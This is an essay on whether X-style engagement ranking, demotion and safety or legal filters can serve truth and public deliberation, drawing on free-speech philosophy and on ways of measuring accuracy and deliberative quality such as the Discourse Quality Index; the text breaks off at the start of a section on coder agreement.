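# Can ranking for engagement, safety or compliance stand in for truth and good public deliberation?

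## How platforms rank and moderate posts

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform's software chooses and orders separately for each user. The simplest kind is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now order posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means any action a user takes on a post, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or time spent watching. Many of these platforms previously used a chronological feed or some other ordering. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop with academics and staff from seven platforms.

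The order of posts matters because few people reach the end. In 2016, Instagram users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the company. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites this figure in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University.

Platforms also moderate posts by removing some that break their rules or the law and showing others to fewer people. How many people see a post depends on both ranking and moderation, which now happen largely inside the same software.

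### One request, step by step

X is the easiest platform on which to trace how a single request is handled, because it publishes much of its code. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August 2026 release includes the code that fetches and arranges posts and the systems that filter out posts that may break X's rules. The fullest public walk-through is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which is one person's reading of the repository with AI help, so some details may be wrong.

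When a user opens the app, X's software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. xAI's *X algorithm*, the official description that accompanies the code, names two main sources. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The search represents the user and every post as lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

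The candidates go to the ranker, which scores them for this user and sorts them by score. X's ranker starts with a neural network that makes about sixty predictions for each post. These include how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, send it to a friend, copy its link or follow its author. The network also predicts how likely the user is to mute the author, report the post or tap "not interested", and how many seconds they will look at it. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that, on platforms in general, the best predictors are often simply how frequently this user engaged with similar posts and how frequently other users engaged with this one.

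Sixty predictions don't make an order, so the ranker has to boil them down to one number. The formula for this is the value model. It is usually a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The neural network learns the chances from data, but people at the company choose the weight each one gets. That choice is the most direct way a platform's view of a good outcome enters the ranking.

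### The arithmetic, in 2023 and now

In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Social Media Today listed the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. (On the day of the release, analysts quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics put a reply at 27 retweets. Twitter edited the file soon afterwards, which probably explains the gap.)

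This example compares two posts using only likes and replies. The model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 2% and 3%. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185, and B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.415. B therefore ranks higher, even though the user is five times as likely to like A.

Those weights have since changed. In August 2026 a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had dropped to 5, according to a Business Insider analysis relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Quoting a post or sending it by direct message also had a weight of 5, following the author 4 and reposting 1. Copying the post's link, which people usually do to share it elsewhere, had the largest weight on that list, at 20.

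X has kept adjusting its ranking since then. In early December 2026, Mick, a user who goes through each code release with an AI model, posted a thread called *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says that predicted replies to these posts do not count. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, but Mick thinks the rule is probably active.

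The same two posts come out like this:

| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.415 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| X, December 2026, author and viewer follow each other | 0.708 | 20 | 0.271 | 0.614 |
| The same, with B labelled as reply bait | 0.708 | 20 for A, 0 for B | 0.271 | 0.014 |

For this pair, B ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than four times as much as a like. A reply weighed 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026, so B still ranked higher after the large cut in the reply weight, but not after the label. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics in August that the ranking had once favoured replies but that this was "no longer true". The published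 weights only partly support his claim, because replies no longer have the highest weight but still weigh far more than likes.

Negative weights can erase a post's lead. The weight on a predicted "not interested" was −43.2 in August and −55.72 by December. With the August figures, B leads A by 0.06, but it loses that lead if the model predicts that the viewer is just 0.14 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on B than on A.

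The weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, as JOPR explains, not counts of what other people have already done. A claim that spread after the August release missed this. It held that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. Reports are also very rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to have any influence. A comment in X's code gives this as one reason for the sizes of the weights. Part of the difference between a reply's weight of 5 and a like's 0.5 likewise corrects for how seldom people reply, so it doesn't mean that X's staff think a reply is ten times as valuable as a like.

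An outsider also can't tell from the weights alone which posts will rank highest, because that depends on the predictions, which depend on the user behavior recorded in the training data. Narayanan argued in 2023 that the data matters much more than the code, and that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

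### Demotion, removal and the final order

X's ranker then adjusts the summed score. It marks down repeated posts by one author: the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor at 25%. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It can raise a new post from a small account to about sixteenth place to test whether anyone likes it. A further step trades some score for variety, so that near-identical posts don't appear together.

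Unlike these adjustments, demotion involves a judgement that a post is bad. Narayanan defines it as leaving up content that the platform deems problematic but showing it to fewer users. Removal takes the post off the platform. Both usually rely on classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to belong to a category such as spam, nudity or hate speech.

Demoting a post slightly more can sharply reduce its reach. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a post spreads from user to user through a network. A 10% cut in the chance that a user sees the post hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. As in an epidemic, the spread keeps growing only if each share leads on average to more than one further share. If that average is 1.2 (an illustrative number, not one from the simulation), a 10% cut lowers it to 1.08 and the post keeps growing, while a 20% cut lowers it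 to 0.96 and the post dies out. A platform that slightly strengthens a demotion may therefore get almost no effect or something close to a removal, and can't easily tell in advance which.

X has a separate set of visibility rules for such decisions, under which each post is shown, covered with a warning that the user can tap through, or dropped from the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face 26 checks that posts from followed accounts skip. Some of the spam classifiers behind these checks catch as much spam as possible but raise more false alarms. X accepts false alarms when it is recommending a stranger's post, and is less willing to hide something a user asked to see. The same post can therefore appear in a follower's feed and be missing from a non-follower's, even though X hasn't removed it.

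Authors have had little chance of noticing a demotion, because reach varies so much from post to post that a demoted post looks like one that got few views by chance. In the August release, X added a page where users with at least ten posts in the past month can download a record of how the ranking system treated them.

These checks run after the scoring. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so the extras can replace any dropped posts. Finally, the advertising software may reorder posts so that ads appear only beside content that advertisers will tolerate.

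### What "optimising" means

Platforms rank posts by engagement because software can use it to decide which post to show one person at one moment. The people who run a platform want revenue and retention, the industry's term for users coming back over weeks and months. Software can't choose individual posts by either goal, but it can observe immediately whether a user engages with each post on the screen. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. It works as a proxy for retention: Cunningham, who has collected results from several companies' experiments, puts the gain in daily users from an engagement-ranked feed at 1 to 9% over a chronological one.

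Besides engagement, platforms pursue two other objectives, safety and compliance. The safety objective is to limit content that breaks, or nearly breaks, a platform's rules on harm. A common measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to such content. Demotion and removal both lower prevalence because they reduce those views. Platforms pursue safety partly for moral reasons and largely because of pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press. Retention doesn't seem to be the motive, since Cunningham observes that demoting sensitive content often loses a platform users, yet platforms still spend about 5% of their total costs on moderation.

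Platforms are also wary of being seen to judge content. Cunningham says they commonly avoid this by demoting posts with engagement patterns that tend to accompany unwanted posts, without considering the content itself. X's December code includes a rule of this kind, built but switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes. According to Mick, X calls this signal "negativity", although the rule doesn't use the post's text.

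The compliance objective is to limit the risk of breaching laws, regulators' demands or legally required procedures. For example, X's code has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations. A comment above the filter quotes the relevant statute.

The phrase "optimises for engagement" is ambiguous because a company can maximise something at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four such levels. In their table, an impression is one showing of a post to one user, and a holdout group is a set of users who don't get the new features.

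| Level | How the company uses the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | As a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking content |
| Holdout comparison | To judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months against a holdout group | Change in daily users, impressions, quality |
| Launch test | To decide after 1 to 2 weeks whether to ship a change | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
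| Ranking formula | To score each post | Predicted click, predicted quality |

"Quality" here means any score that belongs to the post itself whoever is looking at it, such as a spam or informativeness score.

A ranking change can have opposite effects on usage in the short and long term. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. A team that judged the change on a short launch test of watch time would have rejected it. Facebook saw the reverse when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. After a month they were more active than other users, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

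This also makes the weights hard to choose. In principle a company would pick the set that maximises retention, but finding it would take a great many large, long experiments, and estimates from ordinary usage data carry biases that are hard to remove. The workshop participants reported no consensus on how to choose the weights. Those in a value model are partly measured and partly guessed, which is one reason they keep changing.

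X's ranking score adds up predictions of what one viewer will do with one post, and none of them is about whether the post is true or whether the reply it provokes answers the argument. The score could still serve truth and public deliberation, because a proxy can serve a goal that isn't in its formula. When YouTube moved from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time in 2012, retention, a different measure from watch time, went up. But YouTube could check its proxy by counting returning users, and nobody keeps a comparable count of true beliefs gained or good reasons exchanged. Under what conditions, then, could a score like X's, with safety and legal filters around it, do so?

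## What free speech is protected for

Whether a score like X's can serve truth and public debate depends on what speech is supposed to do for people. Philosophers and judges have given different answers, and each answer implies a different way to rank a feed. Most were thinking of governments, which can fine or jail speakers, so their arguments don't automatically apply to ranking.

### Finding the truth

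In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill starts from the premise that people are often wrong and can correct themselves, but only if discussion shows them how to interpret their experience. A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it because they are sure it is false treats their own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill cares about people's grounds for their beliefs as well as whether those beliefs are true. According to The Victorian Web, a site about the nineteenth century, Mill holds that people without free expression have no rational grounds for thinking their opinions true. Mill says that if nobody could question Newton's physics, people could not be as sure of it as they are.

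Mill thinks that more often each side of a dispute has part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked eighteenth-century Europe's pride in its own civilisation. Mill grants that the opinions Rousseau attacked were nearer the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error. A ranker that scored posts for accuracy would therefore have put Rousseau below the people he criticised. But Rousseau still did a service by supplying truths that educated people had neglected, such as the worth of a simple life. Mill concludes that, of two opposed views on a great political question, the one in the minority at that time and place has the better claim to be encouraged, not just tolerated.

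Mill argues that even a wholly true opinion needs opponents. Without them, people hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They can't defend it, and eventually they forget what it means. He adds that people must hear the opposing case from those who believe it, because their own teachers' summary won't do it justice. He exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. A feed built on this principle would show users serious opponents of what they already think. An engagement ranker will do that only for users who tend to react to opponents, and it may pick the opponents who provoke the most reaction over those with the best case.

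Mill also concedes that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian. He says the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". A score built mostly from replies and shares can miss this benefit, since a bystander may do neither. X's ranker also predicts how long each user will look at a post, but viewing time doesn't measure whether the user learned anything.

The American version of the truth argument comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Holmes wrote that time "has upset many fighting faiths" and argued for "free trade in ideas", in which people test an idea by whether it can win acceptance over competing ideas (passage reproduced on the University of Baltimore's page on the case). He made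 an exception for speech that threatens to interfere immediately with the law's legitimate purposes.

Holmes's argument does not by itself justify ranking ideas by popularity. Acceptance is evidence of truth only if people accept ideas at least partly on their merits, and Holmes offers no evidence that they do. Ranking adds another problem because the ranker decides how many people see each idea. Suppose it shows one claim to a million people, of whom 2% come to believe it, and another to a thousand people, of whom 20% do. The second claim was ten times as persuasive to those who saw it, but the first ends up with 20,000 believers and the second with 200, so counting believers mostly measures how widely the ranker showed each claim.

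Some defenders of free speech therefore drop the idea that truth tends to win. They argue instead that officials are bad at telling truth from error and often have an interest in getting it wrong. That is a reason to be wary of any central judge of truth, including a company, but it doesn't support ranking by engagement.

### Governing together

In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government*, the American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn (1948) starts from the town meeting, where citizens discuss and vote on matters such as roads and schools. To vote wisely they need to hear the relevant facts, interests and proposals, so Meiklejohn puts the hearers' understanding ahead of the speakers' wish to talk. For him, it is essential that "everything worth saying shall be said", even if many people never speak. If twenty citizens share a view and one has read out their argument, the moderator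 can stop the other nineteen from reading it again. The moderator can also stop people who are abusive or off the point, and can give each known position a share of the time. But no one may stop a speaker because the view seems false or dangerous.

Meiklejohn's town-meeting defence comes closer than the other classic defences to specifying how a ranker should work. It supports showing users varied posts, and X already has a step that keeps near-identical posts apart. It also supports limits on abuse and rules out demoting a policy proposal for being unwise. But a feed, unlike a town meeting, has no agenda or vote, and users see different selections of posts without knowing what others have seen. Users also usually can't overrule the platform the way Meiklejohn's meeting can overrule its moderator.

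Deliberative theories of democracy set a stricter standard for how people exchange views. For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that anyone may join, where anyone may question any claim and people are swayed only by the better argument. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen similarly holds that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether free and equal people could agree on it by giving one another reasons. On this view, free speech matters because without it nobody could find out whether a law would survive such a discussion. Twenty good speeches might satisfy Meiklejohn even if no speaker responded to another, but they would not satisfy Habermas or Cohen. A ranker based on their ideal would favour posts that give reasons, replies that address the point made, and contributions from people the decision affects.

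How people should talk is more contested. Cohen and the political scientist Archon Fung propose that people in online debate should justify their positions by appealing to a common good, as a norm rather than an enforced rule. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, objects that already privileged people will find this easier, and that a well-made argument may be a sign of cleverness more than of a reasonable position. He would settle for people tolerating and trusting one another enough to talk and to accept a fair decision.

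Mill had a similar worry about demands for good manners. He noticed that people feel offended whenever an attack on their opinion is powerful, and that an opponent they can't answer seems intemperate to them. The majority can abuse dissenters freely, but dissenters lose ground if they answer in kind. A ranker that rewards politeness could therefore push down the minority views that Mill most wanted people to hear. Meiklejohn's moderator would still stop the abuse, so Mill and Meiklejohn disagree in practice about the rude dissenter.

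### Making up one's own mind

Another defence begins with each person's right to decide what to believe. In 1972, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built on this right a theory that restricted the reasons a government could give for limiting speech. Under this theory, a government could not appeal to the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false, or to the harm that follows when speech convinces people that they have good reason to act. A platform that adopted the same restrictions could not demote a post on the ground that readers might believe it.

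Scanlon later gave up this principle because, as he explains in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), it would undermine legitimate laws against false advertising. He now starts from the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders affected by what others say. The weight of these interests depends on the subject, and the right rules also depend on how governments are likely to use a power to regulate. This makes it hard to defend one ranking formula for everything. An audience's interest in not being deceived may justify demoting an advertisement for a fake cure. Demoting a disputed argument about immigration calls for much more caution, because the speaker's interest is stronger and so is the temptation to take sides.

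Scanlon also complains that theories beginning with politics either leave out art or include it only awkwardly. This limits the use of Meiklejohn's meeting as a model for a feed, where much of what people read and watch has nothing to do with voting.

The autonomy argument still has defenders. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on Scanlon's 1972 paper to argue for broad tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Lazar wants to revive autonomy as the basis of a right against interference. He thinks critics rejected autonomy because they expected it to settle too many questions. In ranking, autonomy is a reason to tell users how their feed works and let them change it.

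### Where these goods conflict

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing a primary school. These four invented posts would rank high or low depending on which good the ranker promoted.

| Post | Accurate? | Does it help someone decide how to vote? | What happens in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enrolment fell 12% in five years", posted for the twentieth time that day | Yes | Not if they have already read it | Nothing new |
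| The same figure with a sneer at the parents | Yes | Yes, if the figure is new to them | Parents answer the sneer and ignore the figure |
| "Heating costs have doubled", which the author sincerely believes, though they rose 8% | No | Only with a correction | The town treasurer publishes the accounts |
| A parent explains what a longer bus ride would mean for a disabled child | Mostly not a question of checkable fact | Yes | A person affected by the decision joins in |

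Ranking by accuracy would put the repeated enrolment figure and the sneer at the top and the heating claim at the bottom, and there would be little basis for placing the parent's contribution. Someone who cared about the discussion might put the parent's contribution first and prefer the heating claim, together with the treasurer's answer, to another copy of the enrolment figure.

That last preference depends on who sees the answer. If 10,000 people see the heating claim and only 2,000 of them see the accounts, 8,000 have seen the error without the correction. Mill thought there was always hope when people had to listen to both sides, and that errors harden into prejudice when people hear only one. So the value of a false post depends partly on what else its readers see. A score like X's, which predicts what one viewer will do with one post, doesn't take those other posts into account.

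### Speaking and being heard

Permission to speak doesn't secure an audience, because people post far more than anyone has time to read. Almost everything a platform leaves up goes unseen by almost all of its users. *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves* (Tam, 2025) proposes legal limits on the volume of online speech, regardless of its content. It quotes a 2023 Supreme Court opinion that put Twitter's traffic at 347,000 tweets a minute, or about 500 million a day. Someone who read one tweet every second for sixteen hours would get through 57,600, or roughly one in 8,700 of that day's tweets.

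Lazar defines communication as requiring one person to express something and another to pay attention. He argues that theories of free expression mostly concern the expression. They cover when a powerful body such as a state may interfere, on the assumption that it can also leave people alone. A platform can't do that, because any feed it offers has some order, and newest first is also a choice. It could fully respect everyone's right to post under an endless number of different rankings, so that right doesn't determine which one it should choose.

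He compares platforms to an authority that decides what language a community will speak and can revise that language at any time. Telling such an authority not to interfere would be pointless. The authority would share responsibility for whatever the language made easy or hard to say, and would need some idea of what the language was for.

Lazar concludes that platforms need a theory of communicative justice, meaning principles for fairly distributing the benefits and burdens of public communication. He begins with the interests that communication serves. Some, such as being acknowledged and taking part in real conversation, are worth having for their own sake. Communication is also a means to other things, including knowledge, cooperation, finding a community and entertainment. He also describes a collective good, "civic robustness", which a society has when people subject to someone's power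 can find one another, hold the powerful to account and prepare to act together.

Fairness limits how a platform may pursue these goods. Speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, whatever their race or sex, though talent and effort may still count. Lazar models this on John Rawls's principle for access to jobs. Among audiences, he gives priority to already disadvantaged groups, so that they aren't worse informed or more exposed to abuse. He allows trade-offs between speakers and audiences. A ranker would select content for how well it serves communication in the user's community, as well as for its relevance to the user at that moment.

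The older writers also addressed attention. Mill wanted people to encourage the minority view, and held that truth has a chance only if each side "is so advocated as to be listened to". Meiklejohn would divide speaking time among positions. Scanlon points out that in his 1972 theory he also asked whether policies distributed access to the means of expression fairly. But none of them offers a way to divide attention among millions of posts, and Lazar only partly fills that gap. He names the goods and some rules of fairness, but does not say how much entertainment a platform should give up for a gain in knowledge. He leaves platforms to find measures, and wants democratic governments to set the broad mandate but stay out of daily decisions.

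Many people reject the idea that a platform owes anyone a particular distribution of attention. Cohen and Fung defend a fair opportunity to speak but deny that it includes a right to have others listen. Platforms add that choosing and arranging posts is editing, and that editing is speech. A majority of the Supreme Court largely accepted this position for feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Lazar answers that a company that sets the terms on which other people deal with each other can't treat those terms as mere self-expression. Whoever is right about the law, the editing argument concerns who may choose the ranking. A platform with that right still has to choose an objective, and having the right doesn't make its choice a good one.

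A more serious rival to Lazar's view is that listeners should decide. Its supporters argue that users know what is worth their time, and that a company that overrules them sets itself above them. Lazar grants that a chronological feed treats people more equally in one respect, because nobody judges the merits of their posts. But he thinks it leaves users with tedious filtering and gives up the chance to help the public find issues that concern it. He also argues that platforms shape the preferences they claim to follow, and that some goods are shared. For example, a well-informed voter still has to live with the result of an election if most other voters have been misled.

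"Listeners' choices" can mean users' decisions about what to see, such as following an account or changing a setting, or it can mean predicted clicks, which are guesses about how users will react to what the ranker shows them. The argument from autonomy is much stronger for the decisions than for the guesses. Lazar sees promise in AI agents that would ask users what they want and why, and then search their feeds accordingly. But even if every user made careful choices, the town might still vote on its school without most people having heard from the parents.

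### Does ranking by truth assume infallibility?

Mill's argument from fallibility may not rule out ranking by truth, even though someone has to decide what is true. He defines assuming infallibility as deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the opposing case. Feeling sure of an opinion does not meet that definition. He also lets people act on their best judgement, provided everyone else remains free to contradict it and prove it wrong.

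By that definition, removing an opinion because it is false is clearly at fault, at least where people have no other way to hear it. Demoting it is less so, because people can still find it, share it and dispute the platform's verdict. Suppose a ranker estimates that each of 1,000 claims has a 95% chance of being false. If those estimates are right, about 50 of the claims are true. Removing all 1,000 would hide those 50, whereas cutting each claim's audience from 10,000 to 1,000 would leave people who might recognise a true one and argue for it.

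The defence weakens as the demotion gets stronger. Mill says that facts and arguments must come before the mind to have any effect on it, and a post with ten viewers comes before very few minds. In Narayanan's simulation, a slightly stronger demotion can collapse a post's reach, so a platform could hide a post from almost everyone without intending to.

It is worse if the ranker also demotes evidence against its own verdicts. If it treats a drug's safety as settled and pushes down reports of side effects, doctors who could check those reports may never see them. The verdict then survives because nobody has had the chance to refute it. Mill says that the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint. A platform could do something similar by publishing its verdicts with reasons and reserving some space in the feed for the best-supported challenges. X already gives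 some new posts from small accounts a trial place in the feed, but it does this to see whether people like them.

Mill argued that whether an opinion is harmful is as open to dispute as whether it is false, so deciding either question for everyone requires an equally infallible judge. A platform therefore can't escape the objection by calling an opinion harmful instead of false. This applies to safety rules aimed at opinions, but has little bearing on rules against spam or nudity, where the platform usually isn't judging anyone's view.

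An engagement ranker doesn't judge whether posts are true, so it can't assume infallibility in Mill's sense. It also has an advantage over a truth ranker, because its errors needn't all lean towards what one authority believes. But it still favours some posts over others, and it can leave people just as ignorant of the other side. If someone rarely reacts to posts from political opponents, the ranker predicts little engagement with such posts and shows fewer of them, which leaves the user fewer chances to react. Mill feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than violent conflict between its parts, and a ranker can cause that kind of suppression without anyone ruling that the opponents are wrong.

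The two rankers also differ in how an outsider could correct them. If a ranker demotes the heating claim as false, the author can produce the bills to show it is true. If it demotes the treasurer's accounts because only 1% of users are likely to reply, that prediction may be accurate, and no evidence about heating costs will change it. Ranking by truth is therefore easier to reconcile with Mill than it appears, provided the platform can state what it counts as true and let other people check.

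## How truth and deliberative quality are measured

Anyone who wants to rank posts by truth, or to check whether engagement ranking also favors true ones, needs a way to tell which posts are true. Researchers mostly rely on professional fact-checks, ratings of whole news sites, pooled ratings by ordinary people, or tests of what users know. Deliberative quality covers how far people give reasons, answer opposing views, respect one another and include those affected. Its best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme that political scientists designed for parliamentary debates.

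### Fact-checks and site ratings

A fact-checker picks a claim, researches it and publishes a verdict with the evidence, so that anyone can dispute it. The research is slow. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a study of the volunteers who rate notes on misleading posts for X's Community Notes, points out that most claims never get a professional verdict.

Fact-checkers also look for claims that seem doubtful and are spreading, so they don't check a random sample. Suppose they check 200 of a platform's 10,000 posts and find 150 false. The share of false posts could be anywhere from 1.5%, if every unchecked post is true, to 99.5%, if every one is false. Readers tend to assume unchecked posts are accurate. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), another study of Community Notes, cites a 2020 finding by Pennycook and colleagues that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the others seem more accurate.

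A post can mislead readers even when its claim passes a fact-check. "Enrolment fell 12% in five years" would pass even if the whole fall came in one year, when the council was rebuilding a nearby estate, and families are now moving back. Readers would think the school is slowly emptying. To catch this, a fact-checker has to judge what readers will infer, which is harder to prove than a number. Disputed claims are even harder to check. If the evidence is divided on whether closing a school lowers its pupils' grades, a fact-checker can decline to rule, which leaves a ranker without a score, or give a verdict that later evidence may overturn.

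Fact-checkers also use different scales. PolitiFact in the United States sorts claims into six levels and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia into three, so anyone combining them has to decide where a half-true claim belongs. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd workers' ratings with both organisations' verdicts. The workers also rated correctness and precision separately from overall truthfulness, which might help to identify posts that are accurate but misleading. But the fact-checkers had given only overall verdicts, so there was no expert standard for the other two ratings.

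Staff at companies such as NewsGuard rate whole news sites on practices such as correcting errors, and researchers apply each site's score to all its articles, even those nobody has checked. This makes it practical to study millions of shared links. But a misleading headline from a careful newspaper gets a high score, an accurate report from a careless site gets a low one, and the parent's post about the bus ride gets none because it links to no site. The choice of judges also matters. *Two Fault Lines* cites research from 2020 in which crowd ratings of credibility were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts.

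### Pooled ratings by ordinary people

According to *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Allen and colleagues found in 2021 that politically balanced groups of as few as twelve laypeople could judge news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers, even on contentious political topics.

Averaging reduces error because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If twelve people's errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of their average is 1/√12, or about 29%, of one person's. Political balance can also cancel some errors that aren't independent. If raters on the left score a headline one point too high and raters on the right score it one point too low, the average from an evenly split crowd is correct. Neither averaging nor political balance removes a mistake that everyone shares. If all the raters wrongly believe that heating costs have doubled, their average rating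 of a headline saying so will be wrong too.

This also takes much less work than professional checking. At half a minute per rating, twelve ratings for each of 1,000 headlines take 100 hours. If a professional fact-check takes one working day, checking the same headlines would take 1,000 working days.

Later work is less encouraging about crowds outside such experiments. *The Laziness of the Crowd* describes a 2022 comparison in which crowdsourced notes matched experts in some settings, but in others relied on inconsistent sources and produced nothing usable. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that accuracy depends heavily on how complex and specialised a claim is. *Two Fault Lines* reports that raters with different politics also judge the same biased content differently. Allen's team could choose a balanced group of raters, whereas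 volunteers on a platform choose what to rate.

### Tests of what users know

Fact-checks, site ratings and crowd ratings all describe content. A feed could contain very few false posts, and its users could still learn nothing from it. To measure learning, researchers can assign people at random to different feeds, then ask them factual questions.

Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. Suppose 40% of users pick the right answer from four options. If *k* is the share who know the answer and everyone else guesses at random, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.40, so only 20% know it. A feed that raises *k* from 20% to 22% raises the share of right answers by 1.5 percentage points, and detecting so small a change takes a large and expensive survey. The test also covers only the questions researchers thought to ask.

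People's ratings of their own understanding would be easier to collect, but they can mislead. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to write down what they knew about a policy and what they were only assuming. These participants then rated their understanding 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had watched an unrelated video. They probably knew as much as before, but writing may have exposed gaps in their understanding, which earlier research had shown people overestimate.

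Mill would also want to know whether people can defend what they believe. Argument repertoire, a measure Cappella and colleagues introduced in 2002, comes closer to measuring this by counting the distinct reasons a person can give for each side, though it doesn't check whether those reasons are true.

### Scoring a comment with the Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, built the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) on Habermas's account of ideal discussion. Coders score each speech separately, and score it only if it contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. Suppose a parent in the school debate replies to a neighbour:

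"Dan is right that the empty classrooms cost money. But don't close the school. The next one is a 50-minute bus ride away, which is too much for pupils in wheelchairs. Rent out the top floor instead."

| Item | Codes | The parent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: a formal decision cuts the speaker off, or the speaker complains of an interruption. 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason. 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand. 2: one complete link. 3: two or more | 2: closure means a long ride, which disabled pupils can't manage |
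| Content of justification | 0: a group's interests. 1: neutral. 2a: the greatest good of the greatest number. 2b: help for the least advantaged. Codes 0, 2a and 2b can occur together | 0 and 2b: the comment appeals to the needs of a disadvantaged group |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks. 1: no explicit remarks. 2: at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | As for groups | 1: it rejects closure without insulting the idea |
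| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them. 1: disparages them. 2: mentions them neutrally. 3: values at least one | 3: "Dan is right" |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position. 1: a compromise that belongs to another agenda. 2: a compromise that fits this decision | 2: rent out the top floor |

Another coder might give 3 for justification, because the cost of empty classrooms is arguably a complete reason for renting them out. The instructions allow coders to count an unstated link if its meaning is beyond reasonable doubt, and coders can disagree about whether it is.

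Steenbergen and colleagues add up only the items that vary and correlate with one another in a given debate. For a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues, they added level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. The parent would get 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the average speech got 3.98. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have no agreed thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, so these scores don't show whether the parent or the average speaker deliberated well.

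The index doesn't measure whether the reasons are true or strong. The comment would get the same codes even if the bus ride actually took ten minutes. If the town treasurer posted the accounts to correct the claim about heating costs but proposed nothing, coders following the 2003 rules would not code the post, even though it might be the most useful one in the debate.

The Discourse Quality Index's rules on manners are also odd. A speaker who praises one part of an opponent's argument and insults the rest still gets the top code for respecting that argument, but sarcasm counts as disrespect. Steenbergen and colleagues left out a separate code for politeness because institutions often require polite forms that have little to do with real respect.

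### Do coders and language models agree?

Two of the index's developers tested it by separately coding the 56 speeches in the Commons debate. They agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements, or 87% excluding three kinds of judgement on which both gave every speech the same code.

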